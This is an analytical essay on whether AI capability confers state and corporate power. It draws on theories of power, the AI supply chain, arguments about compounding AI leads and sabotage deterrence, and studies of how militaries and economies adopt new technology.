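# AI capability as a source of state and corporate power

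## What power means here, and what AI capability consists of

AI capability is the ability to build, run and use artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The most capable general-purpose systems at any given time are called frontier AI. A single frontier model can write software, translate a contract and summarise an intelligence file. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these systems. Since the late 2010s, heads of government, technology executives and scholars have described AI capability as a source of power and compared it with armies, national economies and the largest corporations.

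The comparison reached a wide public on 1 September 2017, when Russian President Vladimir Putin opened the school year with a science lesson. "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world," he told the pupils. In the same lesson, he called a monopoly on AI strongly undesirable and promised that if Russia led, it would share its know-how as it shares nuclear technology. The journalist David Meyer reported in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017) that some outlets took the first remark for a Russian plan of conquest.

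A more careful version came four years later from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University. In *National Power After AI*, Daniels and Chang (2021) argued that major innovations change the value of the assets states already hold, and so objected to the picture of a race in which AI makes each side's aircraft and businesses somewhat faster. Railways made steel more valuable, nuclear weapons made uranium more valuable, and modern navies reduced the protection an ocean gave. Industrialisation even changed what states wanted, because conquest had been the main way to gain wealth only while productivity barely grew. They expected AI to make population size matter less and scientific talent matter more, and suggested that defence planners might one day count AI chips the way they once counted soldiers.

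Putin was talking about rule over others, Daniels and Chang about what a state has to work with. The word "power" covers both.

### Three meanings of power

The simplest way to judge an actor's power is to count the resources that tend to win contests, such as soldiers, money, factories and oil. Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the academic study of international relations, listed nine elements of national power, from geography and industrial capacity to national morale and the quality of diplomacy. Later analysts tried for decades to combine such lists into a single index. Daniels and Chang judge that these attempts failed because the proposed measures did badly when applied generally. In 1938 Japan had roughly half the population of the United States and a tenth of its national product, yet it built a navy that challenged the Americans in wartime.

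Power can also mean influence. The classic statement is by the American political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, an article of 1957. For Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who commands the traffic to keep right has no power over the drivers, although every one of them complies. A policeman who turns the same traffic off its usual route does have power over them. Dahl put the difference into a formula, with M for the amount of power:

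M = P(B does x, if A does w) − P(B does x, if A does not do w)

Here w is something A does, such as making a threat, x is the response A wants, and P is a probability. Suppose a student has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays, and ninety-nine in a hundred once the professor threatens to fail him. Then M is 0.98. If the threat makes no difference, M is zero.

Resources are the "base" of power in this scheme. Dahl called the base inert because somebody has to exploit it by some means before anyone else's behaviour changes. A full description of power therefore has to include the base, the means, the scope (which responses A can obtain), the amount and the respondents. Power over different respondents is hard to compare. Dahl could bring ten students to a Friday examination they would rather have skipped, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students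 who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. Dahl thought any judgement about who had more power would be arbitrary unless one first treated the two relationships as comparable. Similarly, we can't say whether an AI company is more powerful than a medium-sized country without specifying over whom and in what matter.

The third meaning, structural power, comes from Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy. In a passage from her *States and Markets* (1988), which Maria Gwynn reproduces in *Trade as a Secondary Structure*, Strange described it as "the power to decide how things shall be done", meaning the power to shape the framework within which states, companies and people deal with one another. She traced it to control over security, production, credit and knowledge. Whoever has knowledge that others need can limit access to it or set the terms of access,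 and Strange thought this kind of power might well lie partly beyond the reach of the state.

Strange used the idea against the belief, common in the 1980s, that the United States was in decline. As Haggart and Germain explain in *Strangely inspired* (2025), she held that although Washington's direct ability to get its way seemed to be weakening, American regulators and firms still defined the markets in which everyone else traded. Haggart and Germain want to revive her framework, but they concede that she never defined a "structure", and they cite another scholar, Carla Norrlöf, who complains that Strange's benchmarks are imprecise. In a narrower version that is easier to test, an actor has structural power where it controls something others must use, such as a supply chain, a technical standard or a platform. The more they would lose by going without it, the greater the actor's power.

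### A company whose model an army depends on

The three meanings of power lead to different conclusions about the relationship between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the department in the summer of 2025, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). By February 2026, Claude was one of two large generative models on the department's classified networks and the only frontier model there, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026). Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of US citizens or to guide fully autonomous weapons. The department promised to stay within the law but would accept no further limits.

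The company had far fewer resources than the military, which had the largest military budget in the world. The company's contract was a tiny part of that budget, and its one significant asset was a model that the military could not quickly match elsewhere. A defence official admitted this to Axios, saying that the other companies' models were "just behind" in specialised government uses.

Neither Anthropic's refusal nor the Pentagon's threat of a blacklist changed the other side's position on the two limits, so Dahl's M was near zero in both directions on that question. After talks failed, President Donald Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, as Fortune (2026) reported that March. The department did have power over its contractors,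 who could no longer use Claude for military work.

Anthropic's structural power over the department showed in how long it would take to replace Claude. Sources told Defense One that it might take three months or more before the military again had an equally powerful tool on its classified networks, and the armed forces kept using Claude in the war on Iran after the order to stop. Swapping one model for another takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but retraining the people who rely on it takes far longer. To make switching easier, the department had arranged classified work with eight companies by May, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies, excluding Anthropic* (2026). None of the eight has as much power over the department as a single supplier had, though the department still depends on the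 industry as a whole. The department also has structural power, because it decides whose products enter its classified networks.

### The parts of AI capability

AI models are one layer of a long supply chain, and the companies that control one layer often do not control the next. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a paper by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, divides the chain into five layers: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. Building frontier AI also requires electricity and researchers, which are not separate layers in this scheme.

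Computing power, or compute, starts with specialised chips. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Chips sold by the American company Nvidia provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *Research and Development*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index. ASML, TSMC and the Korean memory maker SK Hynix have mostly stayed in the chip business. They don't sell well-known chatbots, but the companies that do could not easily replace them.

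The chips go into data centres. The United States hosts 5,427 of them, more than ten times as many as any other country. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five hyperscalers, companies that build and run data centres on the largest scale, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in late 2025.

Data centres in turn need electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran on about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, the latter enough for some 1.5 million American homes. Utilities supply that power under government rules, so governments have leverage over frontier AI that they never had over ordinary software.

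A company or government need not own the compute it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A provider may also compete with its customers. SpaceX, which has its own frontier laboratory, rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Daniels and Chang noted that the US government's supercomputers tend to be specialised for other work and hard for outside agencies to share, so commercial clouds might serve the government better.

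Building a good model takes data and researchers as well as compute. Companies get the data from public and private collections. Researchers are the least secure of the three, because they can leave. The United States has more AI researchers than any other country, but the number of AI scholars moving there has dropped 89 percent since 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

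Two kinds of company hold the models. OpenAI and Anthropic work at the frontier but sell little compute or cloud capacity to others. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, like Alibaba and Tencent in China, are active in most or all of the five layers. Frost and colleagues found that the big listed American firms each worked in two layers on average in the early 2000s and now work in three to four. Whoever holds a model can decide who uses it and on what terms, unless the developer publishes the trained parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, which is called an open-weight model.

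The last part of AI capability is the ability of armies, agencies and firms to use AI in the field. They need staff who know the tool, tests that reveal where it fails, and well-organized data. Daniels and Chang argue that an armed force with thousands of sensors gains little from AI if nobody has labelled, cleaned and combined the data the sensors collect. DefenseScoop quotes the Pentagon as saying that 1.3 million of its personnel had used its general AI platform within five months. That figure measures access and is little evidence of what those people got done.

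### Three claims about AI and power

The most modest claim is that AI adds to the power of those who already have it. Daniels and Chang give reasons to expect this: railways favoured countries rich in the ingredients of steel, and AI tools for research should favour countries rich in scientists. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), likened AI to electricity rather than to a weapon and thought it could either widen or narrow existing gaps. Expensive computing could "help the rich get richer", but commercial technology also spreads fast and might narrow the gap between armed forces. Testing the claim would require comparing the strong and the weak before and after both adopted AI, and showing that AI widened the gap between them. Heavy spending on AI by rich states and companies is weak evidence for the claim, because they spend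 heavily on most things.

A bolder claim is that AI is a resource comparable to armies or economic output. This could be true even if AI strengthened newcomers and weakened established powers. Supporting the claim requires something like an exchange rate between AI and these other resources, drawn from cases in which an actor with strong AI and modest forces or income obtained what used to take large ones, or in which a large army failed for lack of AI. Chip prices can't supply this rate because they measure what buyers spent rather than what they can now get others to do. Dahl's problem with the students and the parked cars also applies here, so a ranking within one task, such as finding targets or breaking into networks, looks far easier to establish than a general one.

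Putin made the boldest claim, that whoever leads in AI could dominate everyone else. In Dahl's terms, M would have to be close to its maximum of 1 for nearly every respondent on nearly every important matter. Meyer connected the remark with a fear shared by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, that AI might advance from present systems to superintelligence too quickly for competing projects ever to catch up. Neither of the more modest claims implies domination. Many states have had formidable armies without ruling the world, and a newcomer that dominated through AI would overturn the existing order instead of reinforcing it.

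Evidence for domination would have to show that the leader's advantage will last longer than rivals need to copy it. It would also have to show that the leader can turn this advantage into something that rivals, including those with nuclear weapons, cannot withstand, and can do so before they react. Overcoming nuclear deterrence is probably the hardest step. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, discusses whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capability into more hands. If it mainly spread destructive capability, more actors might be able to hurt even a leader with by far the best model. No state or company has yet dominated the rest through AI, so for now the evidence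 can only be indirect: how large present leads are, how quickly others close them, and whether nuclear deterrence would survive a rival's much better AI.

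## The view that advanced AI will decide which states are powerful

Putin gave the pupils no argument for his claim that the leader in AI would rule the world, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives one in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He expects sufficiently advanced AI to become "the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation". In his view, a nation without such AI, or even three years behind, could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

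The argument has four steps. A state with advanced AI can copy expert labour at will. It can turn that labour into weapons, intelligence and economic growth. Once AI speeds up AI research, a small lead becomes a large one. A state that falls behind then cannot resist the leader. Each step depends on the ones before it, so moderate doubts about each one add up. Someone who gave each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the conclusion only a 41 percent chance. Critics accuse AI executives of exaggerating, but readers can judge the steps regardless of who proposes them.

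### Experts that a state can copy

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do anything a person can do remotely through a computer, work alone for days or weeks, and act at ten to a hundred times human speed. The chips used to train it could run millions of copies, working separately or as a team, and Amodei calls the result "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

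A country that wants another thousand missile engineers today has to find students and wait years for them to qualify. With powerful AI, it would need only spare chips and electricity to run more copies of the AI, and it could move those copies from missile design to codebreaking in an afternoon. The number of experts a state could put to work would therefore depend on its computing power.

The size of this imaginary country is arbitrary. It has 50 million inhabitants in Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, and 100 million in the June version. In the June version, ten million people each work on military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science.

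*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior American security experts, gives an example of how research turns into military power. If AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, then by 2040 the field will have made a century of progress at the old pace. Submarines with nuclear missiles deter an attack because they are hard to find, and the United States is planning twelve new ones, the Columbia class, to serve for decades. Before the last of them was first deployed, the science would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of its service life. One possible way to find submarines is with superconducting sensors, which can pick up the magnetic trace of a metal hull. AI has shown some promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though Pruet and colleagues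 knew of no confirmed breakthrough.

Copied experts might also work out a rival's secrets. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before others worked it out and published it. A good enough AI could similarly work out a rival's weapon design without espionage. Pruet and colleagues consider an extreme case in which AI predicts people well enough to approximate what ministers said in private.

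Economic growth would shift power more slowly. Amodei thinks powerful AI might sustain growth of 10 to 20 percent a year. At 15 percent, an economy quadruples in ten years, while one growing at 2 percent gets about a fifth larger. If two states started with equal economies, the faster-growing one would end the decade a little over three times as large as the other. That is a big gap, but plenty of states have held out against neighbours three times their size, so the claim of domination has to depend mostly on weapons and intelligence.

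Evidence from early 2026 cast doubt on whether AI capability can be converted into power at all. By the rough estimate of Pruet and colleagues, the United States had more than five million AI chips, which could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. Yet this output had not changed the foundations of national power. Either the models were not good enough or people had not worked out how to use them. Better models would solve the first problem, but if the problem is how to use them, many of the genius-level AIs Amodei describes might also go unused.

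### What a three-month lead is worth

The idea that a small lead in AI could grow into a decisive one reached a wide audience in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He forecast that AI would soon automate AI research, and he expected the US government to take charge of frontier development by 2027 or 2028, which it has not done so far. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a similar course of events month by month, in which a Chinese company tries to catch up with an American one whose AI is speeding up its research. Later writers have mostly kept the argument that automated research could widen a lead, but without the timetable.

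Numbers make the mechanism easier to see. Take a rival that is three months behind the leader. At today's pace it lacks a quarter of a year's progress. Now suppose that on 1 January the leader's AI starts to run research ten times faster. By 1 April the leader has made two and a half years' worth of progress at the old pace, while the rival has only just reached the point where the leader stood on 1 January. The gap in progress is the speed multiplied by the lag:

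10 × 0.25 years = 2.5 years

At that speed, a lead of about three and a half months would produce Amodei's three-year gap. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the same tenfold multiple when it describes a decade of AI development fitting into one year.

The gap need not keep growing. If the rival gets the same speed-up on 1 April, it stays two and a half years' worth of progress behind, which is still only three months on the calendar. Amodei fears a "runaway advantage", in which each generation of AI builds the next and the leader pulls further ahead. That would happen only if research kept accelerating or the rival never got the speed-up, perhaps because it lacked chips. In the second case, the leader would make ten years' progress by the end of the year and the rival one, leaving a gap of more than nine years.

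The example assumes that every part of research speeds up. If programming were half the work and AI did it instantly, research would go only twice as fast. For a tenfold gain, AI has to remove nine-tenths of the time that research now takes. Amodei wrote in January that AI was already writing much of the code at Anthropic and might be one or two years from building its successor on its own. He also warned that writing all the code is very different from doing a software engineer's whole job. Running the copied researchers would also take chips that are needed for experiments. Finally, the example assumes that every year of progress is equally useful and that the rival learns nothing from the leader.

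The tenfold figure is an assumption. It appears in the submarine example, in Amodei's guess about how much faster biologists might make major discoveries, and in Microsoft's aim of fitting 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it. If research ran only twice as fast, a three-month lag would equal six months of progress at today's pace, a much smaller gap than the one between Marines and swordsmen.

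### Gradual, abrupt and spiky gains

A gap in AI progress matters militarily only if it changes what armies can do. Pruet and colleagues distinguish two extreme cases. In the gradual case, AI improves smoothly as states put more resources into it, so a state that is slightly behind has slightly worse AI. In the abrupt case, capability jumps at some threshold, and the first state to cross it may gain a decisive advantage even if its lead was small. "Spiky" AI falls between these cases because it is extraordinary in a few narrow areas and ordinary elsewhere. Their example is the rapid improvement of models in cybersecurity.

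Their best argument for abrupt gains concerns planning. A system's planning depth is the number of successive decisions over which it can reliably work out the consequences. Many military operations contain traps, moves that look attractive until some later point. For example, an army might reroute its supplies through a single port because that is faster, and the enemy might close the port eight decisions later. Increasing a planner's depth from five decisions to seven doesn't help it avoid this trap, but increasing it to eight does. If only one side can plan deeply enough to see past most traps, it can set traps that the other has no means of avoiding.

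This shows that smooth growth in computing can produce jumps in military options. It is less clear how deeply anyone can plan in a real war, where weather, luck and frightened people interfere. Pruet and colleagues allow for this by defining planning depth under realistic noise. Amodei concedes that in chaotic systems even very powerful AI could predict only marginally further ahead than people and computers do today. If war is often chaotic in this way, more computing will eventually stop increasing planning depth.

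Whether AI gains are gradual or abrupt also affects the risk of war. Pruet and colleagues imagine one state that leads in AI and another that is permanently behind. The leader can race ahead or agree to preserve rough parity. The weaker state can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI before it matures. They argue that the weaker state has a strong reason to strike only if the gains are abrupt.

They give no figures, so the ones here are invented to illustrate the logic. Suppose the weaker state loses 30 units if it attacks, including from the leader's retaliation, and the attack has an even chance of stopping the leader's project. If the project goes ahead, the weaker state loses 10 units when gains are gradual and 100 when they are abrupt.

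| | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual gains | 10 | 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 35 |
| Abrupt gains | 100 | 30 + 0.5 × 100 = 80 |

The weaker state does better to wait if gains are gradual and to attack if they are abrupt, although attacking is terrible too. Let L be the weaker state's loss if the leader succeeds, C its loss from attacking, and q the chance that the attack works. Attacking is better than waiting when qL is greater than C, which here means L must be above 60. Spiky AI could put L above or below that threshold. A sudden ability to find every submarine might harm a rival nearly as much as a general jump in capability would, but a sudden improvement in translation would not.

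A state that doesn't know which case it faces would, with these numbers, attack if it put the chance of abrupt gains above about 56 percent. Pruet and colleagues therefore think a state is less likely to attack if it believes it has time to respond. Prominent predictions that a decisive advantage is imminent could provoke an attack even if they were wrong.

The conclusion that only abrupt gains justify an attack also depends on attacks having a high cost. If the cost falls from 30 to 4, as it might with covert sabotage, the weaker state expects to lose 9 by attacking and 10 by waiting, even with gradual gains. The argument therefore holds for open war but is much less secure for a covert cyberattack on a data centre.

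### What might stop a leader

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei lists obstacles to his own claim. He compares intelligence to the pilots of an air force, where hiring more of them does not help if there are no planes left. Experiments on cells, materials and hardware take time no matter who designs them. Physicists with many clever theories can't choose between them without data from accelerators. Some systems are too chaotic to predict, laws and habits slow the use of inventions, and no one can break the laws of physics.

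He replies that greater intelligence makes it possible to get around most of these limits in time. AI might be used to invent a laboratory method that replaces slow animal experiments, or to design the instrument that collects the missing data. This is plausible for medicine, where a cure is still useful if it arrives five years late. But a leader that wants to dominate its rival has to get around the obstacles before the rival catches up.

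Suppose the leader designs a new drone on 1 April and needs eighteen months to build factories for it. A rival three months behind designs the same drone on 1 July. If the rival can build factories equally fast, the leader has the drone to itself for only three months, however many years of research went into the design. A large lead in knowledge can therefore produce only a small lead in weapons. Amodei points out that AI could take over existing machines and speed up work on robots, which would shorten the delay. Cyberattacks need no new factories, and he thinks AI is already strategically important there, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The compounding argument is therefore more convincing for software than for manufactured goods.

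Some researchers also dispute whether more intelligence helps science as much as Amodei expects. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose idea of AI as "normal technology" Pruet and colleagues use to illustrate gradual gains, warn that AI might slow science down by making good predictions from wrong theories, which would lead researchers to keep those theories for longer. Amodei points to biology, where he argues that a small number of discoveries, often by the same few people, drive most progress, and that many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. This is decent evidence that a shortage of clever people held back some fields, but it is little evidence that more intelligence would help much with submarine detection, where the sea is noisy and the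 other side is trying to hide.

Rivals can also imitate the leaders. Many groups are close behind, according to Pruet and colleagues, and improvements in algorithms spread alongside improvements in chips. A follower knows which approach worked and can skip the failures. It may also steal a model, or train its own on the leader's outputs, a method called distillation. Amodei replies that imitation is of limited use to a state without chips. He told an interviewer in January 2026 that the United States was "many years ahead of China" in making chips, as Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) reported. A rival with the same model but a tenth of the chips can run only a tenth as many copies. Amodei's argument holds only if chips remain scarce for the rival and the leader's extra copies make a military difference.

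A discovery made inside a closed data centre may be nearly invisible from outside, which protects the leader. But if AI can rediscover technological secrets from first principles, a follower's AI can do so too, and the leader's inventions will not stay exclusive for long.

Nuclear weapons could still deter a leader that kept its inventions to itself. Amodei admits that a state threatened by an army of drones could respond with a nuclear threat, but he doubts that this would deter a country of geniuses. AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. The leader might also conquer a state through surveillance and propaganda without a nuclear response ever seeming justified. Or it might attack with drones despite the threat, betting that the other state would accept defeat rather than start a nuclear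 war.

He does not claim that any of this will work. "Maybe these things aren't feasible," he writes, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that. This is a fair reason to prepare for the end of deterrence, but it is not evidence that deterrence will end. Even if a state could destroy nine of a rival's ten missile submarines, the threat of retaliation from the tenth could still deter an attack.

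Some people expect countermeasures to restore the balance, because drones can fight drones and cyberdefence can improve along with cyberattack. Amodei answers that countermeasures will work only for a state with comparably powerful AI. He compares a contest against a state without it to a war between humans and mice. If he is right, defence depends on whether more than one state can stay near the frontier.

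### A coalition of democracies

Amodei concludes that democracies should get powerful AI first and hold the lead together. The June essay proposes a coalition whose members share chips and chipmaking machines and deny both to adversaries. They would coordinate safety rules, spread the economic benefits among themselves and defend one another with AI. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression but would keep authority over their own affairs. Less closely aligned countries could join later if they met the standards, and Amodei would ideally like the whole world to join.

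The emphasis on chips follows from the argument about compounding. A rival without enough chips cannot run enough copies of its AI to speed up its own research, so the leader's advantage grows instead of levelling off. Amodei calls chips and chip-making tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. In the January essay, he says selling them to China is like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports that he made a similar comparison in an interview at Davos earlier that month, as the US government moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China.

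Comparing chips to nuclear weapons is a strong claim about a product that also runs chatbots and weather forecasts. A nuclear weapon is dangerous as soon as it arrives, whereas a chip, on Amodei's account, becomes dangerous only together with tens of thousands of others, a good model and enough electricity, and only if the next few years decide who reaches powerful AI first. The comparison can seem reasonable to someone who accepts his timetable, but less so to someone who thinks powerful AI is twenty years away and the chips will be obsolete by then. Amodei would refuse the sales even on a longer timetable, because he expects China to develop its own chip industry anyway and sees no reason to help it in the meantime.

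His second reason for denying chips is safety. A lead of a few years would give democracies a buffer that they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. With a lead of only a few months, any pause for testing might put them behind. Staying ahead and building carefully conflict, since each month of extra care shortens the lead by a month, but a larger lead leaves room for both.

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, makes the same case to Washington and warns that there is limited time to set the terms of competition with China. It describes two possible worlds, which The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* summarises as one in which the United States secures its lead in compute and one in which authoritarian governments set the rules for AI. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the Chinese AI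 newsletter ChinAI, objects that Anthropic and Amodei hold these views as articles of faith and are unwilling to consider contrary evidence. The charge has some force, because Amodei's June essay credits export controls with a major part in the American lead but does not estimate what the lead would be without them.

A deeper objection concerns the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look like aggression to another and the two end up in an arms race that neither wanted. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay in the magazine Current Affairs, argues that Amodei never discusses this dilemma and makes conflict more likely by stressing hostility to China over cooperation. It also objects to giving such power to the US military, which it considers a threat itself. Amodei does worry about democracies misusing AI, and wants to forbid them from using it for mass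 surveillance and propaganda at home. His answer to the arms race is that states outside the democratic coalition can join it.

The payoffs above suggest that when the coalition denies chips to China, China stands to lose more by waiting and so has a stronger reason to attack. A believable offer of membership would reduce that loss. But to join, the Chinese Communist Party would have to give up methods it now uses to govern, and it might not regard that as an offer at all.

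### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* is by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They share Amodei's belief that a lead in AI could become decisive, but draw nearly the opposite conclusion about trying to gain one. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone possessed it might gain a "strategic monopoly" on power, so rivals would try to stop that state from building it.

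Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, others sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference in a training run, go on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the energy supply of frontier AI would also be a target. Because each state knows that the others can do this, none has much to gain from such a bid. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

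They therefore oppose a secret or fenced-off American project to reach superintelligence first, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see and that China would have strong reason to disable. They still want the United States to compete. They regard AI chips as a source of power, and want Washington to secure its supply and keep chips away from terrorists and other rogue actors. To keep the threat of sabotage from leading to a general war, they propose that states build data centres far from cities and make clear in advance what would provoke an attack.

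The analogy with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A missile launch is a definite event, so a state can wait for it before retaliating. But a training run looks much the same whether it will produce a better chatbot or a superintelligence, so a state would have to sabotage it before knowing for certain which it was. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they believed a rival's project endangered their survival, and that it is therefore sensible to make those threats stabilising. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks such threats can easily be avoided, but it does not establish at what point a government should treat a rival's project as grounds for sabotage.

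Deterrence also requires states to see what their rivals are doing. Large data centres are easy to spot, but the work inside them is hard to observe, and Pruet and colleagues think that important advances could take place in a small data centre with almost nothing visible from outside. If a breakthrough came from better algorithms on existing chips, a rival might learn of it too late to respond. Fear of that could push the rival to attack early, perhaps hitting a project that was never close to superintelligence. Inspections might reduce the fear, but the leading state would have to let its rival's inspectors near the systems it most wants to protect.

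## The view that power depends on adoption more than on the best model

Amodei wants democracies to build the best AI first, and the advocates of sabotage want to stop any state from building it alone. Both proposals assume that a state with a much better model could use it effectively. Some political scientists and computer scientists doubt this. States have often had a new technology for years before it made them stronger, and the inventor has not always gained the most from it.

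### An engine rather than a weapon

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz likened AI to electricity and the combustion engine because, unlike a missile, it has many purposes. The same kind of software can tag holiday photos and search drone video. Owning such a technology does little for an army until it works out how to use it, so Horowitz looked at how armed forces had adopted earlier inventions.

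The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, so at first it saw carriers mainly as a way to launch spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and realised that a carrier could serve as a floating airfield and attack on its own. Even after this was clear to everyone, carriers were hard to copy. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master them and failed. Similarly, the Germans, the British and the French all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft in 1940, but the Germans had worked out how to combine them in the fast attack now known as blitzkrieg.

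Horowitz explains such cases with his adoption capacity theory. Adopting a new way of fighting costs an armed force money and disrupts its organisation. The financial cost depends on the price of the hardware and on whether civilian industry already makes it. The disruption is greatest when the change threatens what the force regards as its main job, or the status of the people who run it. A drone that replaces pilots threatens senior officers' careers in a way that software for sorting drone video does not. Horowitz blames bureaucratic resistance for the US military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on aircraft carriers by itself. He thinks the leading military power is most at risk from such resistance, because it is hard to argue for disruption in an organisation that believes it is already ahead.

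In his account, whether first movers or fast followers gain more depends on where military AI comes from. If it comes from commercial products, the ability to build it will spread quickly, and companies in countries such as Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore might soon match the leaders. No state would stay ahead for long on quality, so states would compete on how many machines they had and how well they organised them. Rich countries with small populations, such as Australia, could make up for a shortage of soldiers with machines. But the most important military AI might have no civilian counterpart, as with software that manages a whole battle. Rivals would struggle to copy it, so first movers would keep their advantage for longer, and the contest would mostly involve the United States, China and Russia.

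The Pentagon has since bought its frontier models from companies that also sell to the public, which fits the commercial case. However, one of Horowitz's reasons for expecting AI to spread, that a trained algorithm takes far less computing power to run than to train, now looks weaker. That is true of a single copy, but a state that wants to use a frontier model throughout its armed forces and economy needs many copies, so a shortage of chips can limit adoption as well as invention.

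### Why Japan did not overtake the United States

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a similar argument about whole economies in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding thinks a state rises when it spreads a general-purpose technology, one with uses in almost every industry, through its economy faster than its rivals do. Drezner, Wei and colleagues explain in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), a set of reviews with a reply by Ding, that the book rejects the idea that a state rises by dominating the most important new industry of its day. German chemists made celebrated discoveries in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead because so many of its industries adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts.

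To adopt a technology widely, a country needs what Ding calls skill infrastructure, meaning education and training that produce many engineers who can apply the technology, in addition to the few who can invent one. Mechanics' institutes provided this training through night lectures in the first Industrial Revolution, and by the computer age universities were awarding computer science degrees.

Japan is a useful case because the two theories predict different outcomes. In the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and led in several other new industries, but Japan did not become the world's leading economy. It should have if such leadership were what mattered. Ding finds that computers spread further and faster through the American economy, which had a broader base of software engineers. In Japan, computers never changed service industries enough to raise productivity across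 the country. Even in the United States the benefits were slow to appear. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the American productivity boom came only in the 1990s.

David Kang, one of the reviewers, thinks Japan was never likely to catch up because it had too few people. He also blames its reluctance to reform. The Japanese economy grew by about 1 percent a year between 1990 and 2019. At 3 percent, it would have ended up more than three-quarters larger. Ding answers that in the early 1990s Japan's economy reached 71 percent of the size of America's, and its output per person reached about 85 percent of America's.

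These two figures can't both be based on the same exchange rate. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so with 85 percent of American output per person, its economy would have been only about 43 percent as large. How close Japan came to overtaking the United States therefore depends on how one converts yen into dollars. If it was never close, its failure to do so is weaker evidence for Ding's theory.

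Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen object that Ding does not say in advance what makes a training system effective, but infers it from the outcome. Daniel Drezner makes a similar complaint about the technologies themselves, which are easier to recognise as general-purpose in hindsight. Ding replies that researchers can count how many different kinds of patents mention a technology, but he admits that he has not specified which forms of training work. For AI, the gap about training is the bigger problem, because AI already has uses in most industries and hardly anyone needs a test to see that it is general-purpose. Forecasting who will spread it fastest, however, requires a measure of good training that does not depend on already knowing the winner.

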